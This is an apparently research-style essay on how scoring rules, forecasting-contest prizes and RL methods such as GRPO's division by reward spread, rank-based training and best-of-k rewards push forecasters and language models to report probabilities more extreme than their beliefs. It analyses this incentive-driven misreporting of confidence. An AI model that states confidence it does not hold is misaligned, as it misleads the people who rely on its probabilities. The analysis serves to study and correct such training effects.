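Monroe and colleagues also prove that, with two forecasters, the best report stays near the forecaster's belief when the contest is close and its outcome uncertain. One question can then change the total only slightly compared with the total's spread, and over such a small range the chance of winning is almost a straight-line function of the score. Suppose it stays within ε of a line with slope β. Reporting r instead of the belief p lowers the straight-line part by β(r − p)², and the deviation from the line can offset at most 2ε of that loss. The best report is therefore within √(2ε/β) of the belief.

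The result requires enough uncertainty about the difference between the two totals, and each forecaster must put their own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. Then the bound on the distance between report and belief shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of events. But if one forecaster is even slightly better, adding events eventually makes the winner nearly certain, and the conditions fail. Near-honest reporting is therefore most plausible in contests with enough questions that no single one matters much, but too few to show reliably who is better.

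With more than two contestants, each has to beat the highest score among the others, which is usually well above their own expected total even when all are equally skilled. Monroe and colleagues therefore conjecture that good forecasters in a large field will extremize, meaning they will report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, but that with enough events the best forecaster still wins with high probability in some equilibrium. If so, a contest could pick a good forecaster while collecting distorted forecasts. Monroe and colleagues recommend showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since those who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

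### Contests that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honest reports strictly best in every situation. For fixed rival reports, such a rule can only divide a finite number of outcome patterns into wins and losses, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. They therefore use lotteries. Their first contest, ELF, gives forecaster i the prize with probability

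1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average score of the other n − 1 forecasters)

where Rᵢ is a proper score between 0 and 1. Subtracting the others' average keeps honest reports optimal, because no forecaster can influence the part subtracted. (Kilgour and Gerchak had used the same device for payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.) Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would not work, because that sum can differ between outcomes and so reweights them.

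In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster puts its chance of winning at 50.5% if it reports 80% and 49.9% if it reports 91%. Honesty is now rewarded, but only weakly, and the winner is close to random. With n contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting selects the better forecaster more reliably than this one.

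Their second contest, I-ELF, handles many events by holding one such lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reports are strictly best if forecasters believe the events are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change their beliefs about another. A forecaster's best strategy is then to maximize the chance of winning each lottery separately. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's probability of winning the prize approaches 1. Organizers can also rank all the forecasters by lotteries won.

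The extra randomness makes it harder to identify the better forecaster. If two forecasters' average Brier scores differ by 0.017, the better one wins each lottery with probability 50.85%, so I-ELF needs more than 9,000 independent events to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time. Drawing a pass mark at random applies a similar idea to a single model.

Distorted forecasts can sometimes serve the organizer better than honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average was more accurate when forecasters reported strategically than when they reported honestly. They add that better methods of combining forecasts, which themselves push the average toward 0 or 1, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

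### How current AI forecasting contests pay

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the largest of the contests considered here. Its *FutureEval* includes tournaments in which developers enter their own bots to compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. The main tournament runs three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions and a $50,000 prize pool. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) counts 274 bots in the latest round. A team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question.

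According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each contestant receives a peer score on every question, which is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of the others. Each contestant's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total, except that a negative total earns nothing. Metaculus (2025) applies its standard scoring rules to all its competitions unless a contest's page specifies otherwise.

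The square is convex, so it favors extremizing, which here means moving away from the other contestants' forecasts. The size of the effect follows from the earlier formula, in which the odds of the best report equal the odds of the belief times the ratio of the marginal values of a point. Suppose a bot's belief is 80% on a question where all the other contestants report 60%. The table assumes independent questions, each with a standard deviation of 40 points, and holds the other contestants' totals fixed.

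| Questions | Expected total from the other questions | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 83% |
| 300 | 6,000 | 80.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 83% |
| 300 | −500 | 85% |

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The second row supports this for a strong bot, whose total is so large that one question hardly changes the value of a point. For an average or weak bot, the cutoff at zero matters even with 300 questions, because it limits the bot's losses but not its winnings. Metaculus also pays no prizes below $50, which creates a small pass mark for bots near that level. It typically gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the tournament.

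The previous rule, which Metaculus replaced in March 2024, distorted reports much more. It made prizes proportional to the exponential of a summed relative log score, multiplied by the share of the time a contestant had an active forecast. This is the product measure again. A contestant too small to affect the total payout would have done best by reporting the most extreme probabilities the site allows, 0.1% and 99.9%.

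*New Tournament Scoring*, by Sylvain, explains that Metaculus chose the square partly because prizes proportional to the total were too evenly spread. On data from past tournaments, the old rule gave the best forecaster 41% of the pool on average, while squared peer scores gave 21%. The other criteria were simplicity, two about contestants who join late, and one about very easy questions. The criteria did not include honest reporting, although the chosen rule improved it.

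Besides winning prizes, a developer can advertise a first place. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings on August 20, 2026 of the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together. A bot led with 661 points, and a person was second with 621. Suppose a single question had remained, and everyone believed the probability was 50%. The runner-up would have stayed second by reporting 50%. Reporting 75% would have gained 41 points if right, enough for first place, and lost 69 if wrong. The ranking rewards this gamble because it raises the chance of winning from zero to one half, but the prize formula discourages it because it lowers the expected square of the total by about 4%.

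Entering several bots would make this easier, because each could bet on a different outcome. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows only one prize-eligible bot per user, while the 2017 Kaggle contest allowed two submissions.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes a ranking whose main measure is the Brier Index, defined as 1 minus the square root of the mean Brier loss. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The square root doesn't change the order, so the index gives the same ranking as the mean loss. Kučinskas and colleagues originally inferred from this that the index is also strictly proper, which does not follow, and they have since published a correction. For a single question, the index is the straight-line payment, so the best report is 0% or 100%. For 100 questions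 with a belief of 90% each, the best report is about 90.4%. The index is harmless for presenting results, but training on it in small batches would favor reports more extreme than the model's beliefs.

### Choosing by rank and training on rank

Ranking finished models and picking the best one does not change what any of them reports. FutureEval's model leaderboard works this way, since Metaculus runs each model with a fixed prompt and scores the answers. But a model that misstates its confidence can still rank first by luck. Suppose three models give the same answers, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but one model always reports 60%, one 70% and one 80%.

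| Questions | 60% ranks first | 70% ranks first | 80% ranks first | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 19% | 24% | 34% |
| 100 | 12% | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

On 20 questions, the honest model is the least likely of the three to win outright, because it wins only if the number of right answers is close to what it expects. On 1,000 questions, it almost always wins. Witkowski and colleagues make the same point about hiring forecasters through contests. With enough events, the top scorer is expected to be nearly as accurate as the best contestant, provided that contestants don't adjust their reports to win.

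Training on rank removes that condition. Suppose a developer samples several reports on one question and rewards only the one with the best score. If the model believes its answer is 70% likely to be right and the samples are 50%, 70% and 90%, the reward goes to 90% when the answer is right and to 50% when it is wrong, so the honest report never wins. Over many such questions, 90% wins seven times out of ten, so the updates favor it, and a sample of 100% would beat it in turn. Ranking total scores over many questions weakens this effect because the honest report can then come first. A developer who repeatedly keeps the top-ranked version of a model and builds the next one from it is also training on rank, and the table suggests that this would preserve honest reports poorly if the tests were short.

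## Dividing rewards by their spread within a group of samples

Training on rank favors extreme reports because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard way to train language models on scores, can lose much of the same information through an ordinary-looking rescaling step. On a forecasting question, one round of GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each ending in a probability.
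2. A program scores every response against the outcome, which is the same for all of them.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The quotient is the response's advantage.
5. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

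Suppose the model's belief is 70% and four responses report 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The last two columns average over the two outcomes, weighted 70% and 30%.

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if not | Average after subtracting the mean | Average after also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
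| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The honest report still has the highest expected score after the subtraction, but after the division, training slightly discourages it and most strongly encourages a report of 90%. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not, so the division enlarges the gain from overconfidence about three times as much as the penalty.

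### Subtracting the mean

The group mean includes the response's own score, so in a group of G responses, subtracting the mean leaves 1 − 1/G times the gap between that score and the average of the others. The others' average depends on the outcome but not on the confidence reported in this response, so subtracting it lowers the expected score of every possible report by the same amount. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update keeps its direction for any group of two or more and only becomes smaller, by a quarter in a group of four. A related method, RLOO, avoids this reduction by subtracting the mean of the other responses only.

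The proof requires that each response's reward not depend on the other responses. A proper score meets this condition because it depends only on the response's own report and the outcome, but some rewards do not. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same variety as people in a given country. Each response lost reward if another response in its group gave the same answer. With two responses per question, the model trained with GRPO converged on the majority answer, and the squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method reduced it to 0.08. Subtracting the group mean caused the increase, and also dividing by the group's spread made little difference (0.51).

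### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues found that, in large groups, dividing rewards by their spread (standard deviation) pushes the model's reports toward what they call a tilted target. This target is the model's belief in each outcome divided by the spread of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It equals the model's belief only if the spread is the same under every outcome.

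For a yes-or-no event the rule is

target odds = belief odds × (spread if the event does not happen)/(spread if it does)

This is the marginal-value formula for curved rewards, with the value of one more point replaced by one over the spread. In the example above, the target odds are 7/3 × 0.168/0.057, or about 6.9, which is a probability of 87%. Of the four reports, 90% is the closest.

When groups are small, as they often are in practice, the divisor also depends noticeably on the response's own score. *Cord* (2026), which studies a different kind of language model, leaves out the division for this reason. Gao and colleagues point out that with only two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The higher report then gets the same push when the event happens as the lower report gets when it does not. At any belief above 50%, the higher report is therefore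 favored on average, however far it is from the belief.

### How a small tilt reaches the end of the scale

As training goes on, a model's reports on a question usually become more alike. Suppose they cluster closely around some value r, and ignore the tiny constant. Over such a narrow range, the spread of the scores is the spread of the reports times the slope of the score. For the Brier score the slope is 2(1 − r) if the event happens and −2r if it does not, so the second spread is r/(1 − r) times the first. Any smooth, strictly proper score gives the same ratio, because an honest report at belief r requires r · S₁′(r) + (1 − r) · S₀′(r) = 0. Therefore

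target odds = belief odds × r/(1 − r)

If the model starts out honestly reporting a belief of 70%, the target odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, which is about 84.5%. Once the reports reach that target, it moves to 92.7%, and then to 96.7%. Each round multiplies the odds by another 7/3, and this stops only at 100%. A belief of 30% leads to 0% in the same way. At a belief of exactly 50%, the target equals the current reports, so training doesn't push them in either direction.

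There is no stopping point because, in a narrow cluster, the division cancels the slope of the score. A report one standard deviation above the average gets an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, so its average advantage is 2p − 1. This is the straight-line payment from the first section, under which the best report for any belief above 50% is 100%. The division therefore turns a strictly proper score into an improper one, in which different beliefs have the same best report.

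The tilt is absent when the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, because the two spreads are then equal by symmetry. It appears as the reports gather on one side of 50%. A large enough constant in the divisor would also remove it, but Ye and colleagues, for example, used 0.000001, which is far too small.

A model whose reported confidence has drifted to the end of the scale is also unlikely to move back. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values it samples. If every response reports 99%, every advantage is zero.

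### Testing the division on yes-or-no outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered the problem and tested it twice, using the log score as the reward. The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing one of 99 reports, from 1% to 99%, in each category.

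With standard GRPO, the reports went to 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and to 1% for every category below it. Without the division, they settled close to the true rates. RLOO and PPO, which also do not divide by the spread, produced well-calibrated reports too. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the score instead of a group mean.

Bereket and Leskovec's other test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and results from a large gene-editing (CRISPR) experiment. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. They balanced the data so that half of the cases were strong effects, and tested the model on genes whose perturbation it had not seen in training. They sampled four responses per prompt. AUROC again measures ranking quality, as in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scores.

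| Data | Training method | Calibration error | Ranking quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial | GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Artificial | RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Artificial | PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% |
| CRISPR | GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| CRISPR | GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| CRISPR | RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
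| CRISPR | PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The artificial result matches the derivation almost exactly. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 50% average 75%, so reporting 99% for all of them overstates the rate by 24 points on average. Ranking quality drops because reports with only two values can't distinguish a 55% category from a 95% one. Accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on which side of 50% a report falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed both problems.

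Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, might be responsible. They repeated the training on the artificial data with ten updates per batch and a very tight limit, and every method gave nearly the same results as before.

The CRISPR comparison puts GRPO at some disadvantage. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was step 180 each time. They also used step 180 for GRPO, to see where it ended up, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. Stopping GRPO earlier would probably have given a less overconfident model.

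### A larger model and events with many outcomes

Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their news-searching forecaster, built from the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air. Most of their events had more than two possible outcomes, and the test events had about eight on average. They trained with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. The table gives the results after 39 training steps on 3,188 forecasts. The Brier loss sums the squared gaps over all of an event's outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

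| Reward | Divided by spread | Brier loss | Mean log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

An invalid forecast, such as one whose probabilities do not add up to one, gets the worst possible score. This exaggerates the effect of the division under the Brier reward. Leaving out each model's invalid forecasts gives a Brier loss of about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it, so invalid forecasts account for about half of the original gap. Under the log reward, the losses become 0.78 and 0.68, and invalid forecasts account for almost none of the original gap.

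With the log reward, training with the division produced forecasts no better than giving every outcome the same probability, which would have had a loss of 0.771. They were also worse than GLM-4.5-Air's forecasts before any training, which had a loss of 0.731 on these events. The model trained with the division still named the right outcome about as often as the one trained without it.

Ye and colleagues split the Brier loss on forecasts that were valid under both versions into reliability (which measures miscalibration), resolution (which measures discrimination) and the uncertainty of the events. Dividing by the spread mainly worsened reliability. Models trained with the division were more confident and concentrated their probabilities on fewer outcomes, while their ability to sort likely outcomes from unlikely ones changed less. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial test, the division eventually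 destroyed discrimination within each side of 50% as well. Ye and colleagues' models may not have drifted that far after 39 steps.

This experiment is an imperfect test of the formula for two reasons. The formula assumes that all responses in a group rely on the same evidence, but here each response was based on its own searches. Also, the confidence intervals that Ye and colleagues report cover variation between test events, not between training runs.

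### The tilt can also flatten

With two outcomes and closely clustered reports, the tilt always favors the more likely one. Ye and colleagues warn that with more outcomes, the tilt can instead flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes in other ways. They prove that it sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes also have the smaller spreads, but this condition need not hold.

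Suppose a model believes an event's three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Its responses cluster around these honest values and differ only in how much they give the favorite, with the rest split evenly. Under the Brier score, slightly raising the favorite's probability raises the score by 9 units if the favorite wins and lowers it by 6 units if either other outcome occurs. The tilted target therefore divides 40% by 9 and each 30% by 6. After rescaling, the favorite has 31% and the others have 35% each.

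The favorite loses its lead because its chance of winning is below one half. After the division, a response that gives the favorite more probability gains one unit 40% of the time and loses one unit 60% of the time. An event with eight outcomes will often have a favorite like this, so Ye and colleagues could not have predicted from the formula alone that their models would become overconfident.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

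All the responses in these experiments had the same outcome. When a model rates its own answers, a group may contain both right and wrong answers, which changes the effect of dividing by the spread. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes GRPO with this division as the typical way to train a model to report confidence in its own answers.

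RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. In a group where half of the responses report 70% confidence and half report 80%, reporting 80% instead of 70% raises the reward for a right answer by 0.05 and lowers it for a wrong answer by 0.15. The table shows how dividing by the group's spread changes these amounts. In the mixed group, right and wrong answers report 80% equally often.

| Answers in the group | Standard deviation of rewards | Gain from 80% if right | Loss from 80% if wrong |
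|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| All right | 0.025 | 2 | – |
| All wrong | 0.075 | – | 2 |

In the mixed group, the division multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the balance between them still favors honest confidence. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the gain and the loss become equal and much larger. The tilt should therefore appear mainly on questions where the model gives the same answer every time, and those questions should have the most influence on what it learns about confidence. If most such answers are right, the model would learn to report 100% for them. I derived this prediction, and the experiments above do not test it.

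Models can also overuse a few confidence values for other reasons. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that language models' stated confidence clusters on a handful of values even before reinforcement learning. Their method still divides rewards by the group's spread, but it reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and adjusts that number directly rather than through a reward. The division therefore affects only the text the model writes.

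Several developers leave the division out. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, removes it along with a correction for response length that had favored longer outputs. Turtel and colleagues also trained without the division, as did Tan and colleagues, whose models were well calibrated under the RLCR reward. But without a matching run that used the division, Tan and colleagues' results can't show how much leaving it out mattered.

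### Why developers divide in the first place

The division has advantages in the setting it was designed for. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) credits it with making training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards and the signal less noisy. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain the advantages in more detail for mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

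If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √[p(1 − p)]. Ge and colleagues prove that the variance, p(1 − p), also limits how sharply the objective for that problem can curve. Where it curves little, training can safely take larger steps. Dividing by the standard deviation automatically multiplies the step by 2 for a problem the model solves half the time, and by about 10 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time.

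Ge and colleagues prove that dividing rewards by their standard deviation speeds up convergence when that deviation averages less than 0.4 over problems and training steps. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that problems do not interfere with each other. In practice, dividing raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones by step 300, but the gap then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems showed no clear gain.

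This argument is compatible with the evidence against the division. The proof by Ge and colleagues assumes that each answer has a fixed reward, as it does on a mathematics problem. In a large group, the division then only changes how much weight the problem gets (see the first section). On a forecast, the reward and therefore the divisor depend on how the event turns out, so the proof gives no reason to expect the division to help with probabilities.

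### One response, many questions

A developer could also ask for many probabilities in one response, add up their scores and divide only the total by its spread within the group. That spread depends on all the outcomes, so any single outcome should affect it less.

The more questions a response answers, the less the divisor depends on whether any one answer is right. Suppose a response answers n independent questions, the model's belief is 70% on each, and its reports vary slightly and independently around 70%. With the Brier score, the variance of the total is the variance of a single report times the sum of the squared slopes of the per-question scores at 70%. A right answer adds 0.6² = 0.36 to this sum and a wrong one adds 1.4² = 1.96, so the sum averages 0.84n. Changing one answer from right to wrong adds 1.6 whatever n is. This increases the divisor, which is the standard deviation of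 the total, by a factor of 7/3 with one question and by about 1% with 100.

We calculate the tilted target for each question by averaging the reciprocal of the spread over the outcomes of the other questions. The last column repeats this calculation as the reports change, as in the single-question case.

| Questions per response | First target from an honest 70% | Where the drift ends |
|---|---|---|
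| 1 | 84.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 70.2% |

The tilt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and somewhere between two and ten questions a small, stable overstatement replaces the runaway drift. Adding independent questions similarly reduces the distortion caused by applying a smooth curve to an average score.

Independence matters as much here as it did there. If all the answers rest on one fact, they are right or wrong together, the spread of the total changes by the full factor of 7/3, and a hundred questions are no better than one. How the reports vary matters less. If some responses are more confident than others on every question, rather than only on some, the division favors them whenever the share of right answers exceeds the average report. This pulls reports toward the median share of right answers, which is 0% or 100% for one question but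 close to the model's belief for many questions.

When only the total is scored, the model needs more samples to learn the same thing, because the reward for each report also depends on luck on all the other questions. Dividing rewards by their spread across a whole batch of prompts, which Ge and colleagues tested on mathematics, should weaken the tilt for the same reason as scoring the total, without merging the questions into one response.

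No experiment seems to have measured how the tilt changes with the number of questions, so the table is an untested prediction. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has the closest existing setup. Its model states a confidence for every sentence of a response, and GRPO acts on one combined reward. That reward includes a Brier-based term but gives a larger weight to matching the model's internal confidence. A direct test would train the same model on the same questions, with either one or ten per response, and compare results with and without the division in each case.

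## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and which randomness it acts on

Standard reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward, while risk-sensitive methods give extra weight to its best or worst results. This can change which confidence reports are best, depending on whether the method compares results across the different ways an event might turn out or across different responses from the model while the outcome stays the same.

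### Methods built for language models

Training on average reward often makes a model repeat the solutions it already favors. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to keep it exploring. For each prompt, they maximize

(1/β) ln E[e^(β × reward)]

where the expectation runs over the model's possible responses, and then average over prompts. This is the certainty equivalent of an exponential curve, with β = −θ, so a positive β is risk-seeking. As β grows, the objective approaches the highest possible reward.

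Their rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a prompt with probability q, the objective becomes (1/β) ln[1 + (e^β − 1)q]. This rises with q, so the model still does best by answering correctly. But a small increase in q counts e^β times as much on a prompt the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves, which is 7.4 times as much at β = 2, the value they recommend.

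On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 28.6% of problems in one attempt, compared with 26.6% under GRPO. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that chance rose from 37.5% to 42.0%, while single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also want more exploration, but they use a risk-averse objective in *RiskPO*. GRPO learns nothing from a hard question if every sampled answer is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. They therefore group questions into bundles of five and score each bundle by its number of right answers. Bundle scores in the lowest fifth of the distribution get extra weight, and differences among scores in the top fifth don't count. On two easier mathematics sets, accuracy averaged 68.3% with bundles of five, 66.7% with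 bundles of ten and 65.8% without bundling.

On six harder sets, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best of the other methods. Two of these sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and solving three more AIME problems accounts for 60% of the model's lead over DAPO.

Jiang and colleagues favor risk-seeking training and Ren and colleagues favor risk-averse training, but they apply the risk measure to different things. Jiang and colleagues compare responses to a single prompt, where emphasizing the best results gives hard prompts more weight. Ren and colleagues compare scores across questions, where emphasizing the worst results has the same effect, and they found that a risk-seeking version of their method did worse.

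Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned fine-tuning guards against rare harmful responses by averaging over the worst responses. The share it averages over, α, is an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. In a test with a 70-million-parameter model, the worst fifth of responses averaged 8.54 on a safety score, although training had not included that value of α. The average was 8.58 for models trained only for that value and −2.83 for the untrained model.

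None of these studies measured stated confidence, and no other risk-sensitive study of language models appears to have done so. Ren and colleagues write about preventing "overconfidence", by which they mean the model's sampled responses becoming too alike. The nearest experiment is in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, where a model lists several answers with a confidence for each. Its reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average Brier loss. Confidence was better calibrated for the set as a whole, but the reward is a plain sum and average, so the experiment doesn't show how risk measures affect calibration.

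### Risk over outcomes and risk over samples

Suppose a model believes an event is 70% likely, and may report different probabilities when asked repeatedly. A risk measure can cover everything that is uncertain, including the outcome. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponential objective this way for control tasks, applying it to an agent's whole return, including the randomness of its environment. Applied to forecasts, this objective causes the hedging and extremizing already derived for curved rewards.

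The method of Jiang and colleagues would work differently. All the responses to one prompt face the same outcome, so the exponential average covers only the model's own samples. The average over prompts comes afterwards. Among questions where the belief is p, the event happens in a share p of cases. With the log score, e^(β × score) is r^β if the event happens and (1 − r)^β if it does not, so the objective is

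p · (1/β) ln E[r^β] + (1 − p) · (1/β) ln E[(1 − r)^β]

Let m denote the model's average report. The average of a concave function is at most the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), and this gives the best policy for every β.

When β is below 1, the first logarithmic term is at most ln m. For β between 0 and 1, this follows because r^β is concave, so E[r^β] ≤ m^β. For negative β, r^β is convex and the inequality reverses, but dividing by β reverses it back. At β = 0, the term is the average log score, and E[ln r] ≤ ln m. The same argument applied to 1 − r shows that the second term is at most ln(1 − m). The objective is therefore at most p ln m + (1 − p) ln(1 − m), the expected log score of always reporting m. This bound is highest at m = p, and a model reaches that maximum only by reporting p every time.

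**When β = 1**, the objective equals exactly p ln m + (1 − p) ln(1 − m), so any mixture of reports that averages p is optimal.

When β is above 1, r^β is convex and equals r at 0% and 100%, so r^β is less than r for every report in between. The objective is therefore at most (1/β)[p ln m + (1 − p) ln(1 − m)]. The model reaches the maximum only by reporting 100% with frequency p and 0% otherwise.

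The table compares the two kinds of risk for a belief of 70% under the log score.

| β | Risk over outcomes and samples | Risk over samples only |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | Any mixture averaging 70% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% seven times in ten, 0% three times |

At β = 2, risk over samples makes the average report match the model's belief, although each individual report is extreme. A reader could estimate the belief by averaging repeated reports, but would need 84 of them to bring the standard error down to 5 percentage points.

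*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) points out that the exponential objective with a positive β is concave in the probabilities of the model's possible responses, so a mixture of responses can do strictly better than any single one. With an expected reward, which is linear in those probabilities, some single response is always among the best.

Honest, constant forecasts would remain optimal under Liu and colleagues' worst-fraction objective with any proper score. The average score over a model's worst samples can't exceed its average over all samples, and the two are equal if the model always gives the same forecast.

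### The limit for the Brier score

With the Brier score, constant honest reports remain optimal up to β = 2. For positive β the objective is concave in the mixture, so it is enough to check that mixing in a little of some other report r never helps. With d = r − p and Y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the condition is

e^(−βd²) · E[e^(2βd(Y − p))] ≤ 1

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on such averages, limits the expectation to e^(β²d²/2), so the condition holds whenever β ≤ 2.

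Jiang and colleagues tested β values of 2, 4 and 8. At β = 4 with the Brier score, a model whose belief is between 2% and 98% would do best by mixing reports of 2% and 98% so that they average to its belief. At β = 2, honest reports are still best, but a model with a belief near 50% has almost no incentive to report it consistently. If its belief is 50%, alternating between reports of 30% and 70% lowers the objective by only 0.001, compared with 0.04 for the average Brier score. These results assume scores between 0 and 1, and doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling β.

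### When the model rates its own answers

If a model chooses its own answer, its responses to one prompt can include both right and wrong answers. A risk measure over samples then also acts on whether each answer is right. Suppose 70% of the responses to a prompt are right and the model can't tell which. At β = 2, the best report is 93% under the Brier score and 99% under the RLCR reward.

If the model gives the same answer every time, its responses are all right or all wrong, and honest reports remain optimal at β = 2. Dividing by the group's spread should do the opposite and distort confidence mainly when the answers all agree. A developer who tested a risk-sensitive method only on event forecasts could therefore miss the distortion in the model's confidence about its own answers.

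### Rewarding the best of k samples

Some developers reward only the best of k responses, because users often sample several and keep one. For forecasts, the best response is the highest probability if the event happens and the lowest if it does not, so this method rewards the model for varying the probabilities it reports.

The cutoffs behind proper scores give the exact optimum. Let F be the share of reports at or below a cutoff t. If the event happens, the best of k independent reports falls short at that cutoff only if all k are at or below t, which has probability F^k and costs 1 − t. If the event does not happen, it falls short only if all k are above t, which has probability (1 − F)^k and costs t. The expected loss at the cutoff is

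p(1 − t)F^k + (1 − p)t(1 − F)^k

which is smallest when

F/(1 − F) = [(t/(1 − t)) / (p/(1 − p))]^(1/(k − 1))

F goes from 0 to 1 as t does, so one distribution of reports is best at every cutoff and therefore under every strictly proper score. Half of its reports lie below p and half above. For a belief of 70%, the reports spread out quickly as k grows.

| Samples (k) | Range of the middle half of reports |
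|---|---|
| 1 | 70% only |
| 2 | 44% to 88% |
| 4 | 8% to 98% |
| 8 | 0.1% to 99.98% |

If a single response could list k forecasts, the result would be worse, because listing 0% and 100% would earn a perfect score on every event without giving any information about how likely the event is.

Whether training reaches this optimum depends on how it credits each response. Gao and colleagues show that if every response in a group receives the group's best score, subtracting the group mean leaves no training signal. Their corrected method credits each response with what it adds to the group's best score. With reports of 50%, 70% and 90%, the honest 70% earns no credit, just as it earns none when only the top-ranked sample is rewarded. If the event happens, the 90% report earns credit for raising the best Brier score from 0.91 to 0.99. If it doesn't, the 50% report earns credit for raising the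 best score from 0.51 to 0.75. Credits like these are never negative, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of one best-of-k method they tested to its lack of negative advantages.

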